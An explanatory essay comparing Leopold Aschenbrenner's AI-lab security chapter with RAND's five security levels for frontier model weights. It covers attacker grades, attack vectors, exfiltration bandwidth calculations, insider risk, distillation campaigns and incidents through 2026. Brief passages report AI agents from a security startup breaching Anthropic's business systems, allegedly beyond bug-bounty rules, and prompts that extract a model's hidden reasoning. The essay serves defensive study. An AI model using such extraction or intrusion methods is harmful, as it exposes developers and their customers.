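# Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI lab security proposals and RAND's security levels for model weights

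## The two documents and RAND's five security levels

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. The developer stores them in a very large file, and anyone who steals a copy can run the model without the developer's restrictions. Two texts on how to prevent such theft, especially by foreign states, came out within a week of each other in 2024. One is a technical study by RAND, a nonprofit research organization in California. The other is a chapter in an essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had lost his job at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, that spring.

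RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights* on 30 May 2024, after an interim version in 2023. Sella Nevo, director of RAND's Meselson Center, wrote it with four RAND colleagues (Ajay Karpur, Jeff Alstott, Yogev Bar-On and Henry Bradley) and Dan Lahav of the security company Pattern Labs. It covers the weights of frontier models, meaning models that match or exceed the most capable ones of their time.

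"Lock Down the Labs", the security chapter of Situational Awareness, followed on 4 June. Aschenbrenner came to the subject from economics and AI research. He grew up in Germany, graduated from Columbia University at 19, and worked for the Future Fund, a foundation financed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, until Bankman-Fried's business collapsed in November 2022. He then joined OpenAI's superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems more capable than humans. His essays treat artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human mental abilities, as a real possibility by about 2027, with superintelligence to follow. Fortune (2025) reported that he has since based a hedge fund's investment strategy on the essays.

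### Aschenbrenner's security memo at OpenAI

Aschenbrenner had raised the same concern inside OpenAI. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, released the same day as the essays, he said that in 2023 he wrote an internal memo on the company's security. He considered the security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods for building better models or training them with less computing power. He showed the memo to a few colleagues and members of the leadership, and said most of them found it helpful. After a major security incident some weeks later, he sent it to a couple of board members. OpenAI's human resources department then gave him an official warning. By his account, someone in that department also told him that worrying about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party was racist.

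OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in the spring of 2024. Woo and Palazzolo, reporters at The Information, wrote that the company had dismissed him and another researcher for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner told Patel that the alleged leak was a brainstorming document on future safety and security measures, which he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback. When he asked what in it was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He also said the company told him outright that it was firing him instead of warning him again because of the earlier warning over the memo. By his account, the memo was a major reason for the dismissal, alongside the leak allegation and some smaller complaints.

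OpenAI denies that the memo led to his departure. Its spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the New York Times that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that they "did not lead to his separation." The article is available in The Star as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). It also made the breach public. Early in 2023, a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details from employees' discussions of the company's technology, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and houses its models. Executives told staff in April 2023. They took the intruder for a private person, knew of no link to another state, and did not inform the FBI.

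The two sides also disagree about the order of events. In another part of the statement, quoted by CryptoSlate, Bourgeois said that OpenAI had dealt with the incident and told its board about it before Aschenbrenner joined. Aschenbrenner places the incident a few weeks after a memo he wrote as an employee. He may have meant a different incident; otherwise one of the two accounts is wrong. It is well documented that he warned the board about theft by foreign states, but he and the company dispute whether the warning was part of the reason he lost his job, and there is only his word against OpenAI's.

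### How RAND built its levels

By 2024 some AI companies had published voluntary policies, such as Anthropic's responsible scaling policy and OpenAI's preparedness framework (both from 2023), that tied stronger safeguards to more capable models. These policies often named the attackers a model should be safe from, but had no concrete plans for the security measures needed. RAND set out to identify the measures needed against each kind of attacker, so that a company and a government official could mean the same thing by "secure against criminals" or "secure against a state".

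RAND relied mainly on interviews with 32 experts (the report's conclusion gives the number as 31). Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. Six worked on information security for governments, and six were prominent in the security industry. Four were independent AI experts who had previously worked at frontier organizations, and two specialized in insider threats. RAND also drew on academic papers, government guidance and press reports of real attacks.

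Working with these experts, RAND first sorted attackers into five grades of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time, money and prior access behind a single operation. It then compiled 38 attack vectors, distinct methods that could bring an attacker closer to the weights, in nine categories. Many are ordinary, such as tricking an employee out of a password. Others use zero-days, software flaws that the maker does not yet know about. Some are specific to AI, such as distillation, in which the attacker trains a new model on another model's outputs to copy its abilities. The list also covers bribery, tampering with suppliers' products and armed break-ins. RAND included a vector if it found a real case of its use, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts reported cases that had never become public.

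The experts then scored the feasibility of each pairing of a vector with an attacker grade from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20 percent, 2 means 20 to 40 percent, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80 percent. Each score applies to one operation against an average technology company with only basic security, roughly SL1. For methods meant to defeat a particular defense, the experts had to assume that the company has that defense. An attack counts as successful if it directly helps the attacker toward the weights, even if other steps must follow.

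The experts gave first estimates, then RAND sent them provisional scores to criticize. They could also argue in person at workshops. Most commented on fewer than half of the vectors. RAND describes the published scores as a "center of mass" of opinion rather than mathematical averages, and it disregarded opinions that known cases contradicted.

RAND used the scores to help decide the security level at which each protective measure belongs. A measure enters at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on the vector it defends against. Bribery, for example, scores 1 for OC1 and OC2 but 4 for OC3, so defenses against it start at SL3. Side-channel attacks, which read secrets from signals such as a machine's electromagnetic emissions, score 1 up to OC3 and 2 for OC4, so defenses against them start at SL4. A military takeover of the site reaches 2 only for OC5. RAND also adjusted the lists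 of measures over several rounds of consultation, partly because measures interact and partly because any one of them may fail.

An attack with a score of 1 can still succeed, and RAND notes that many attempts together have a better chance than one. If each of ten independent attempts had a 10 percent chance of success, the probability of at least one success would be 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65 percent.

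RAND counts eight vectors that are probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but open to OC4 or OC5. Its published scores in fact show nine:

- deliberate backdoors in access-control products
- model extraction, which reconstructs a model through queries to it
- side-channel attacks
- evasion of physical access controls
- penetration of hardware protections
- armed break-in
- military takeover
- planting a candidate among job applicants
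- leverage over the organization as a whole

A company that has only ever defended itself against criminals may have given none of these any thought.

The experts gave similar answers about purely digital attacks but very varied ones about physical intrusion, human intelligence and supply chains. They also agreed much more on what OC1 to OC3 can do than on OC4 and OC5, so the scores behind SL4 and SL5 are the least certain in the study. RAND suspects that the scores tend to underestimate the threat. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public, and states probably have methods that outside experts have not yet discovered. The scores also describe what was feasible in 2024, and RAND marked AI-specific attacks, social engineering and password cracking as methods that could change very rapidly.

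### The five levels

Each security level is defined by the attacker grade of the same number and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | What a system at this level does | Upper limit of the matching attacker grade | Independent security layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Can likely thwart amateur attempts | OC1: one person with limited professional expertise, several days, $1,000, no existing infrastructure or access | No number set |
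| SL2 | Can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts, of moderate effort or without a specific target | OC2: one broadly capable professional, several weeks, $10,000, personal attack infrastructure, no existing access | No number set |
| SL3 | Can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats | OC3: ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million, major attack infrastructure, no existing access; also insiders, with fewer resources but significant access | Two |
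| SL4 | Can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | OC4: 100 people from several professions, one year, $10 million, vast infrastructure and state resources such as legal cover | Four |
| SL5 | Could plausibly be claimed to thwart most of the operations that the top cyber-capable institutions rank as their highest priority | OC5: 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion, state infrastructure built up over decades | Eight |

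*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprinted these definitions unchanged when it extended RAND's scheme from weights to algorithmic secrets.

RAND places insiders and criminal gangs at the same security level because defending against either costs about the same, though the measures only partly overlap. SL2 is therefore not designed to protect against a disgruntled employee, even though RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks at that level.

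The same country can carry out both OC4 and OC5 operations. RAND estimates that the most capable nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. The difference between the two grades is largely how badly a government wants the target. A laboratory that is safe at SL4 could therefore become vulnerable without any change in its own defenses if a foreign government made it a higher priority.

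The layers in the last column provide defense in depth, meaning that an attacker who defeats one control still faces another that does not depend on it. RAND first requires these layers at SL3, where a defender must assume the attacker already has some unexpected access or ability. It doubles the number of layers at SL4 because states hold large stocks of zero-days and other techniques that may be years ahead of public knowledge.

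RAND describes SL5 more cautiously than the four lower levels. A system at those levels "can likely thwart" its attackers, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of them. A company that put every SL5 measure in place would have a reasonable argument, but no assurance, that its weights were safe from a state's top-priority operation. The caution reflects disagreement among the experts RAND interviewed. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, and others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an operation at OC5.

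### A scale and a demand

RAND's levels describe what it would probably take to keep a model safe from attackers of a given capability. RAND does not say which models need which level, and it offers its lists of measures as information for security teams, not as a standard. But it warns that if AI becomes much more capable within a few years, adequate security will require investments that start immediately and go well beyond the current course.

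In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner expects AI to become the top priority of every intelligence agency in the world, and he wants American labs to be able to withstand China's Ministry of State Security at full strength. RAND classes that attacker as OC5, so his "state-proof" security corresponds roughly to SL5. In June 2024 he wrote that without better protection, the labs would leak the key breakthroughs for AGI to China within 12 to 24 months. He thought the weights would need state-proof security in three to four years if AGI arrived by then. Because the necessary infrastructure takes years to build, he called for a crash effort to start immediately.

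Aschenbrenner wants data centers to be air-gapped, meaning completely separated from all outside networks. This would apply to both the clusters that train models and the inference clusters that run finished models for users. Research staff would work from a SCIF (Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility), a room or building approved for highly classified information. The hardware would support confidential computing, which protects data even while a chip is processing it.

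Much of this also appears in RAND's lists for SL4 and SL5, and Aschenbrenner draws on RAND's study. He concedes that he cannot give a proper account of what security for AGI will require, and calls the study the best public resource on the subject. He also uses it to measure how far the laboratories fall short. He writes that Google DeepMind admits to being at level 0 of its own scale, and that it would need level 4 to have even a chance against priority efforts by the most capable states. To determine which attackers each DeepMind level is meant to withstand, he relies on DeepMind's claim about how its levels correspond to RAND's.

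Where the two documents recommend the same measure, they agree partly because Aschenbrenner borrowed from RAND, so their agreement does not amount to two independent findings. The shared recommendations rest mostly on the judgment of RAND's experts. Aschenbrenner's dates are his own and depend on his forecast of AI progress. He bases his picture of careless laboratories on what he saw at OpenAI, what acquaintances in the field told him, and a few public cases, such as the indictment of a Google employee who copied AI code into a notes application and carried it out as PDF files.

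## Model weights and algorithmic secrets: what each document would protect

Aschenbrenner wants American laboratories to protect both their model weights and their algorithmic secrets, and in Situational Awareness he gives the secrets priority. RAND's study covers only the weights. Both start from much the same observation, that know-how takes up little space, many people inside a laboratory have it, and they can carry it out in their heads. RAND concludes that the weights are more practical to guard, while Aschenbrenner concludes that far fewer people should know the methods.

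### Aschenbrenner's case for putting secrets first

Aschenbrenner argued that a state that stole the weights of OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2024 would have gained little, because it would still have lacked the recipe for the next model. He thought stolen weights would become most dangerous once a model could do AI research by itself, because even a country that was far behind could then run copies of the model to catch up. The laboratories were already working on the methods for building such models in 2024, so he thought the methods needed strong protection years before the weights did.

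Aschenbrenner measures the value of algorithmic secrets in computing power. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same performance with less computing, and Situational Awareness puts the trend at about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, or a factor of roughly 3.2. At that rate, algorithmic progress multiplies effective computing power by about 32 in three years and 100 in four. Aschenbrenner compares this with the American export controls on Nvidia's chips, which he thinks make computing perhaps three times as expensive for Chinese laboratories. By his figures, leaking one year of algorithmic progress would cancel out the controls.

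The factor of 100 is an upper limit on the value of four years of secrecy, because Chinese laboratories also make their own discoveries. If they progressed at half the American rate without any leaks, they would be behind by a factor of 10 after four years, which is still more than the factor of three from export controls. Secrecy would be worth less than the export controls only if Chinese researchers found more than about three quarters of the gains (in orders of magnitude) by themselves.

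Some discoveries might matter more than any multiplier, because a laboratory without them could be stuck however many chips it had. Aschenbrenner believed that developers were running out of internet text to train on, and that beyond this "data wall" more computing power alone would not produce better models. He expected developers to get past it with methods such as reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward, and with training data that models generate themselves.

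He also argued that the leading laboratories had stopped publishing. Until a few years before he wrote, anyone could read about the basic design of language models and many of the tricks for training them efficiently, which he thought was why freely available models were fairly good in 2024. With the best work secret and universities contributing little, he expected a few American companies to pull far ahead unless their methods leaked. He thought leaks very likely because thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with hardly any background checks, and a Chinese laboratory could offer any one of them $100 million to change sides.

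Aschenbrenner still thinks the secrets can be protected. He estimates that only dozens of people at a laboratory need the full details of a given breakthrough, and that a company can vet and closely monitor that many. He cites quantitative trading firms such as Jane Street, which keep their secrets even though several people told him they could destroy their firm's advantage in an hour's conversation with a competitor.

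The example shows that private companies can protect secrets simple enough to pass on in conversation. But trading firms mostly guard their secrets against business rivals, not a foreign intelligence service, and the example may leave out firms that lost their secrets and went out of business. Many trading firms also pay departing employees to stay out of the industry for months. California, where most of the leading AI companies are based, does not enforce most such agreements.

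Aschenbrenner accepts that more people need to know the basic idea of a breakthrough than its details. But for some breakthroughs, the idea may be most of what a competitor needs, and just learning that an approach worked can save months of failed experiments.

### Why RAND covers only the weights

RAND gives two reasons for its choice, one about risk and one about feasibility. The weights combine everything that went into a model: the data, the algorithmic improvements and the computing power. The computing power reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Reproducing a model requires all of these, but someone who steals the weights needs only the model's architecture (its structure before training) and computers to run it, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). A thief might be able to infer the architecture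 from the weights.

The weights are also easier to protect. Frontier models take up terabytes, so a company has a chance of noticing when someone copies one. Employees use the weights often, but few tasks require a full copy, and a company can give staff software that lets them work with a model without reading the file. RAND sees no comparable solution for the architecture, which is far smaller and which researchers and engineers need to know for their daily work. Much training data comes from public websites or commercial suppliers, so the developer does not fully control it.

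RAND left the architecture, training data and source code out of its study to keep the work manageable, but it still regards them as important to a company's security.

The two documents also differ on what makes a model worth protecting. A thief who steals the weights gets one finished model with all its capabilities, but not necessarily the ability to build a better one. Stealing a method yields no model, and the method is of little use without chips, data and skilled staff, but it can improve every model the thief trains. China has all three, though its access to advanced chips is restricted. A terrorist group has none, so only the weights would be worth stealing for it.

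### One bribed engineer

Suppose a foreign intelligence service bribes an engineer who works with a model and knows how the laboratory trained it. The weights fill one terabyte, and the engineer has described the training method in a 30-kilobyte note, about 5,000 words of plain text. If the laboratory caps outgoing traffic at 1 megabyte a second, sending the weights would take about 11.6 days, while sending the note would take 0.03 seconds.

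One of RAND's suggested setups has a much lower cap of 400 kilobytes an hour, which keeps yearly output below 1 percent of the size of the weights. RAND also warns that a thief may not need the whole file, since a less precise copy can perform well and even part of the weights might be useful. It therefore advises companies to plan as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are.

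| Outgoing limit | Full weights (1 terabyte) | A tenth of that (100 gigabytes) | Note on the method (30 kilobytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte a second | 11.6 days | 28 hours | 0.03 seconds |
| 400 kilobytes an hour | 285 years | 29 years | 4.5 minutes |

The lower cap makes it infeasible to copy the weights through that connection, but it barely delays the note. The engineer could also explain the method in person, without using the network.

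RAND also suggests letting engineers work freely with the weights on an isolated network, in a room that no electronic device may enter or leave. RAND points out that this relies on people being able to carry out very little information in their heads or on paper. That assumption is safe for a trillion bytes of numbers, but the engineer's 5,000 words would fit on a few sheets of paper.

The two documents therefore emphasize different defenses. RAND would restrict what people can do with the weights, using software that returns only a model's answers or a limited amount of other output. Some of its experts considered output limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and harmful to that work. Such limits can't protect a secret that someone can pass on in conversation, so Aschenbrenner concentrates on the people who know it. He wants labs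 to vet and monitor these people, and to divide up knowledge so that each person knows only what the job requires.

Compartments reduce the number of people worth bribing. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 86 percent if 2,000 people know the secret (1 − 0.999<sup>2000</sup>) and about 4 percent if 40 do. A determined state would not choose its targets at random, so the real benefit could be smaller.

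The two approaches overlap in practice. From SL3 upward, RAND also recommends background checks and insider-threat programs, which would protect algorithmic secrets as well as weights.

### Thefts and break-ins since 2024

Aschenbrenner forecast that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026. Judging the forecast requires knowing how Chinese companies got their methods. They could have stolen them, but they could also have read them in published papers, worked them out independently, or trained their models on the answers of American models, so a Chinese model that catches up is not in itself evidence of theft.

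The best-documented theft is by the Google engineer Linwei Ding, whose case Aschenbrenner cited. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) cites prosecutors as saying that Ding uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files described Google's AI chips, its networking technology and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. While still at Google, he founded a company in China that planned to train large models.

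A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts but let the theft convictions stand. Economic espionage requires a connection to a foreign state, and the judge found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. Business Today reports that he was also fined $25,000, while Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives the fine as $2,500.

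The case supports Aschenbrenner's claim that an insider could take valuable documents from even a well-protected company. It does not confirm his forecast, because Ding copied the files before Aschenbrenner made the forecast, the files concerned infrastructure rather than a breakthrough in training, and the prosecution did not prove that Ding acted for the state.

Two incidents in October 2026 are harder to classify. On 9 October, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, TechSpot reported in *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026). OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. The Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty. If the accusation is true, the target was conversations in the room. RAND lists eavesdropping among its attack vectors, but limiting a server's output would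 not have prevented this recording.

In the other incident, researchers at the security startup Cathedral said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) describes the dispute that followed. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations. Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of the company's bug-bounty program, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

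Neither company reported losing weights, which fits RAND's view that weights are the easier asset to defend. The loss of a secret is much harder to rule out, because someone can read it without removing anything. If Cathedral's account is right, its agents got into the kind of system where employees may discuss unpublished work.

### Publication and distillation

The Chinese company DeepSeek offers the clearest example of a breakthrough that reached China without proven theft. OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and kept most of its training method secret. DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, in January 2025 and published a paper describing its training. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning, which Aschenbrenner had named as a likely next step. It had the model attempt problems with checkable answers, mainly in mathematics and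 programming, and rewarded correct answers.

The underlying algorithm compares several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. DeepSeek described it in the February 2024 paper *DeepSeekMath*, months before o1 and Aschenbrenner's essays appeared. Independent discovery is therefore a good explanation for at least that part of R1, though o1 may have shown DeepSeek that the general approach was worth pursuing. The paper also weakens the premise about publication, because a Chinese competitor openly published an important method even though American companies had become secretive.

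American officials also accuse DeepSeek of distilling American models, which means training its own models on their answers. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models since 2024, as Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about it. A Chinese embassy spokesman rejected the accusations as an attack on China's AI development, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

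According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies listed a dozen American models that DeepSeek had used to produce training data for R1 and another model. One of them, Grok 4, came out half a year after R1, so the list cannot cover only the original R1. The list also doesn't show how much of the original R1's ability came from distillation and how much from DeepSeek's own method.

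Distillation can be legitimate. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that major AI companies routinely distill their own models into cheaper versions, and that academics commonly use the technique on commercial models. The agencies object to unauthorized access on an industrial scale. They describe fraudulent accounts, resellers that strip out information about the user, and prompts that get a model to recount the hidden reasoning behind an answer.

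In this process, no weights leave the company and no employee has to betray it. The copier obtains some of a model's abilities, and perhaps reasoning that the developer meant to keep private. Aschenbrenner's chapter does not discuss this kind of copying, and vetting staff or isolating data centers would not prevent it while a company sells access to its models. RAND does list it. At SL3 it recommends watching for unusual numbers of queries, both from single users and across all users, so that a company can detect an attack made through many fake accounts. But the Chinese companies allegedly spread their requests over several providers, each of which would see only a part, so the agencies urged American developers to share what they know about such campaigns.

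They also suggested quietly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. The Next Web objects that customers wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers without knowing it.

### The gap between American and Chinese models

Aschenbrenner expected American laboratories to be years ahead if they could keep their secrets. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The gap in test scores has sometimes looked almost negligible. Stanford's AI Index put the difference at 2.7 percent in the spring of 2026, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026).

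By December the gap looked much larger. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and came twelfth. Part of the change comes from the test, because Artificial Analysis added harder tasks and more unpublished questions at the end of October. The same Kimi model had ranked fourth on the previous version.

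Leaked American secrets could explain a gap of months, but so could open publication, distillation and capable Chinese researchers, and the scores do not show how much each contributed. No public case shows a key training breakthrough reaching China through theft within the 24 months of Aschenbrenner's forecast, but this is only weak evidence against the forecast because successful espionage usually stays secret.

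The December scores are evidence against the most extreme version of the fear. Aschenbrenner quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who assumed in 2024 that China was downloading all American AI research every night. If that were still happening, Chinese companies would have every American method almost as soon as it existed, and only a shortage of chips or other resources could explain why their best model is 18 points behind.

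## The measures compared, and whether they can be carried out

*Situational Awareness* lists some of the measures that Aschenbrenner thinks security against state actors would require. Most have a counterpart in RAND's lists, usually at SL4 or SL5.

| Aschenbrenner's demand | Nearest measure from RAND | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Air-gapped data centers for training and inference | Completely isolated network for training and much research; special tamper-proof hardware for serving users | SL5 |
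| Physical security like that of the most secure military bases | Several armed guards at all times; nobody works with the system alone | SL5 |
| All research staff in a SCIF | SCIF-grade protection for any system that holds or can access the weights | SL5 |
| Extreme vetting and security clearances | Background checks for all staff (SL3); for people with direct access to the weights, a program like the one for US nuclear weapons personnel (SL4) | SL3, SL4 |
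| Regular integrity tests of employees | Occasional integrity tests | SL4 |
| Substantially reduced freedom to leave | None | – |
| Rigid division of knowledge | Caps on how many people have each kind of access to the weights; nothing comparable for research knowledge | SL3 |
| Multi-key sign-off to run any code | Approval by at least two people for changes to sensitive code | SL3 |
| Technical advances in confidential computing | Confidential computing "when available" | SL4 |
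| Extreme scrutiny of hardware suppliers and strict limits on outside software | Hardware and software only from the company itself or extremely reliable sources | SL5 |
| Constant testing by the NSA or similar | Tests by an outside team with a record against capable foreign intelligence services | SL4 |

Some of these measures match only loosely. Aschenbrenner would put every researcher in a SCIF, while RAND's recommendation covers only systems that can reach the weights and does not ask for government accreditation. He wants several people to approve any code before it runs. RAND asks for this only when someone changes sensitive code, and at SL4 it adds a delay of at least 24 hours so colleagues have time to notice a malicious change. Aschenbrenner doesn't explain what he means by reduced freedom to leave. He presumably wants to stop employees from taking what they know to a competitor,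 which is a bigger danger for training methods than for weights.

RAND also recommends many measures that Aschenbrenner leaves out. At SL4, a company has a security team of about 100 people, at least ten of whom have hands-on experience of state-level hacking. The team can veto product decisions. The company also vets its investors, and it tests its isolation by continuously running software inside the protected area that tries to copy itself to the internet. At SL5, executives and people who handle sensitive material get bodyguards and counterintelligence support.

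### Serving users from an isolated system

Aschenbrenner wants inference clusters to be as secure as training clusters. This is because he expects companies to have far more computers for running models than for training them, and to face overwhelming pressure to use the inference clusters for automated AI research. The most valuable weights would then be on those clusters, which he fears will be much less protected.

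RAND exempts production use from full isolation at SL5 because a computer without any outside connection cannot answer questions from the public. Training and most research that needs direct access to the weights would take place on a completely isolated network. At most 50 gigabytes a month could leave that network, on small encrypted storage devices, after several people had reviewed the transfer. At that rate, removing a full copy of a 1-terabyte model would take 20 months, but removing a copy compressed to a tenth of the size would take only two, so the protection depends heavily on the reviewers.

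To protect model weights while a model serves users, RAND proposes a device that would run the model and allow limited further training but could not output the weights. Organizations already keep important encryption keys in similar devices, called hardware security modules, which are sealed and can use a key but never reveal it. In 2024, RAND knew of no working example for model weights. RAND left open how many such devices could work together efficiently, whether they should be able to copy weights to one another, and how to stop an attacker from reconstructing the weights from the model's answers.

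Even SL4 would make it hard to run a public service. RAND suggests using hardware to limit a protected site's total output to about 5 percent of the size of the weights per year, though it says the exact threshold needs more research. For a 1-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or 1.6 kilobytes a second. At six bytes a word, the whole site could send about 260 words a second, or roughly one short answer per second. A company could serve more users by compressing the text or by running many sites, each with its own copy of the model and its own limit. But a thief with access to 20 such sites could take a different twentieth of the weights from each and have all of them within a year.

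People in the field still count the special hardware among the things to be developed. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields what AI security needed most. Confidential computing ranked fourth in importance and a tamper-proof module for weights ranked eighth. Nevo is a senior author of this paper too, so it is not fully independent of the RAND study. Aschenbrenner also wants better hardware protection, but warns that attackers regularly get around hardware encryption through side channels.

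### Private effort or government project

RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Some of the measures depend on that help directly, such as a short list of trusted hardware suppliers and advice on tamper-proof enclosures.

RAND's SL5 is a compromise among experts who disagreed about whether it was excessive or hopeless, and about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that the weights could not be secure unless that number fell to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or infeasible. The most controversial measures were those that would most reduce productivity and collaboration.

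Aschenbrenner is more pessimistic about private companies. In Situational Awareness he cites an unnamed security expert, who estimated that China could probably still steal the weights of an AGI despite an all-out private security effort if this were its top priority. The expert thought only "more or less, a government project" could reduce the probability to single digits. Aschenbrenner does not say how the expert reached this estimate, so it should be treated as one person's opinion. His own reasons are easier to assess. A government can vet employees intensively, threaten leakers with prison, guard data centers, and draw on the NSA's knowledge of how states attack. He concedes that the government's own security record is imperfect, and RAND's examples of severe breaches include breaches of several US intelligence agencies.

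The RAND study left the government's role out of its scope. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (Nevo, 2025) covers that role, with a proposal much closer to Aschenbrenner's. The White House would coordinate a national effort over two to three years. The Department of Defense or the Department of Energy would start with small pilot sites that run models but do not train them. These sites would test the part that RAND had left unsolved. That department would then lead construction of full-scale SL5 data centers, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own the data centers and operate them in partnership with companies, much like the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Every quarter, the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems with zero-days, physical break-ins and deception, and the owners would have to fix critical flaws quickly.

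Nevo thinks companies will not do enough on their own because they would suffer only a fraction of the harm from a theft, and because a company that spent heavily on security when its competitors did not would fall behind them. He considers a highly secure AI data center unlikely without government support, and he and Aschenbrenner now largely agree on this.

Nevo and Aschenbrenner differ on when to use the strongest protections. Nevo wants the country to have the option of SL5, with tools and sites ready in case a model turns out to need them. He argues that preparing would not in itself slow AI development. Aschenbrenner wants laboratories to tighten security immediately, then adopt extreme measures within a couple of years as foreign espionage intensifies.

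### The draft SL5 standard

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project at the Institute for Security and Technology, is working on this option. It aims for companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch on SL5 within six months of deciding to. In March 2026 it published a first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The contributors include OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, though they do not necessarily endorse all of it. The draft's 43 controls add to a standard US government catalogue and cover only measures that take years to prepare.

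Thiergart and colleagues avoid the problem of serving the public because their SL5 network is air-gapped and has no publicly accessible parts. They have in mind a company that is close to fully automating AI research, and they expect it to earn more and more from using its best model internally. Isolated inference clusters like those Aschenbrenner wants then become practical, because all the users are on the same closed network. A company that also wanted to sell access to that model would still have to solve the problem RAND raises.

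The network can connect several sites, including offices in San Francisco, over encrypted lines. Inside it, separate enclaves hold the weights, each within a single facility. Only approved and cryptographically signed code runs in an enclave, and a physical limit on outgoing data is meant to prevent theft even if nobody notices the attempt. Larger transfers must go on encrypted storage devices, which could make training one model across several data centers infeasible. Thiergart and colleagues list this as an open question.

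Their draft also protects research and software that could help an adversary build a comparable model. It therefore covers much of what Aschenbrenner calls algorithmic secrets, which RAND's study left out. Employees with the most sensitive access would have to accept restrictions on what they do after leaving the company. This is the closest any of these proposals comes to the reduced freedom to leave that Aschenbrenner describes.

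Thiergart and colleagues doubt that companies can do all this alone. They call private vetting inherently limited, leave open whether it can be enough for SL5, and note that state laws in California and Illinois may restrict staff monitoring. The chips are another obstacle. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a separate processor to isolate their memory, and the makers of such chips don't design their protections to withstand physical attacks. New security features take years to develop and must be in the design before production starts.

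### Security at the leading companies in 2026

Anthropic has tried out part of such a system. In May 2026, it announced in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with deadlines, that it was postponing work on isolated networks to focus on more general security improvements. After initial discussions, it was skeptical that such networks were feasible within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive.

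In October, Anthropic reported that it had built a prototype of its main research workflows and infrastructure under extreme security. It had run workloads in the prototype to measure how much the security reduced productivity, but gave no figure. It had not focused on making physical security equally strong. It planned to deploy inference systems in isolated environments soon, and had begun introducing some of the necessary controls into its real systems. This work suggests that the May assessment may have been too pessimistic about the network itself, but a prototype without strong physical protection is weak evidence about whether a state could break in.

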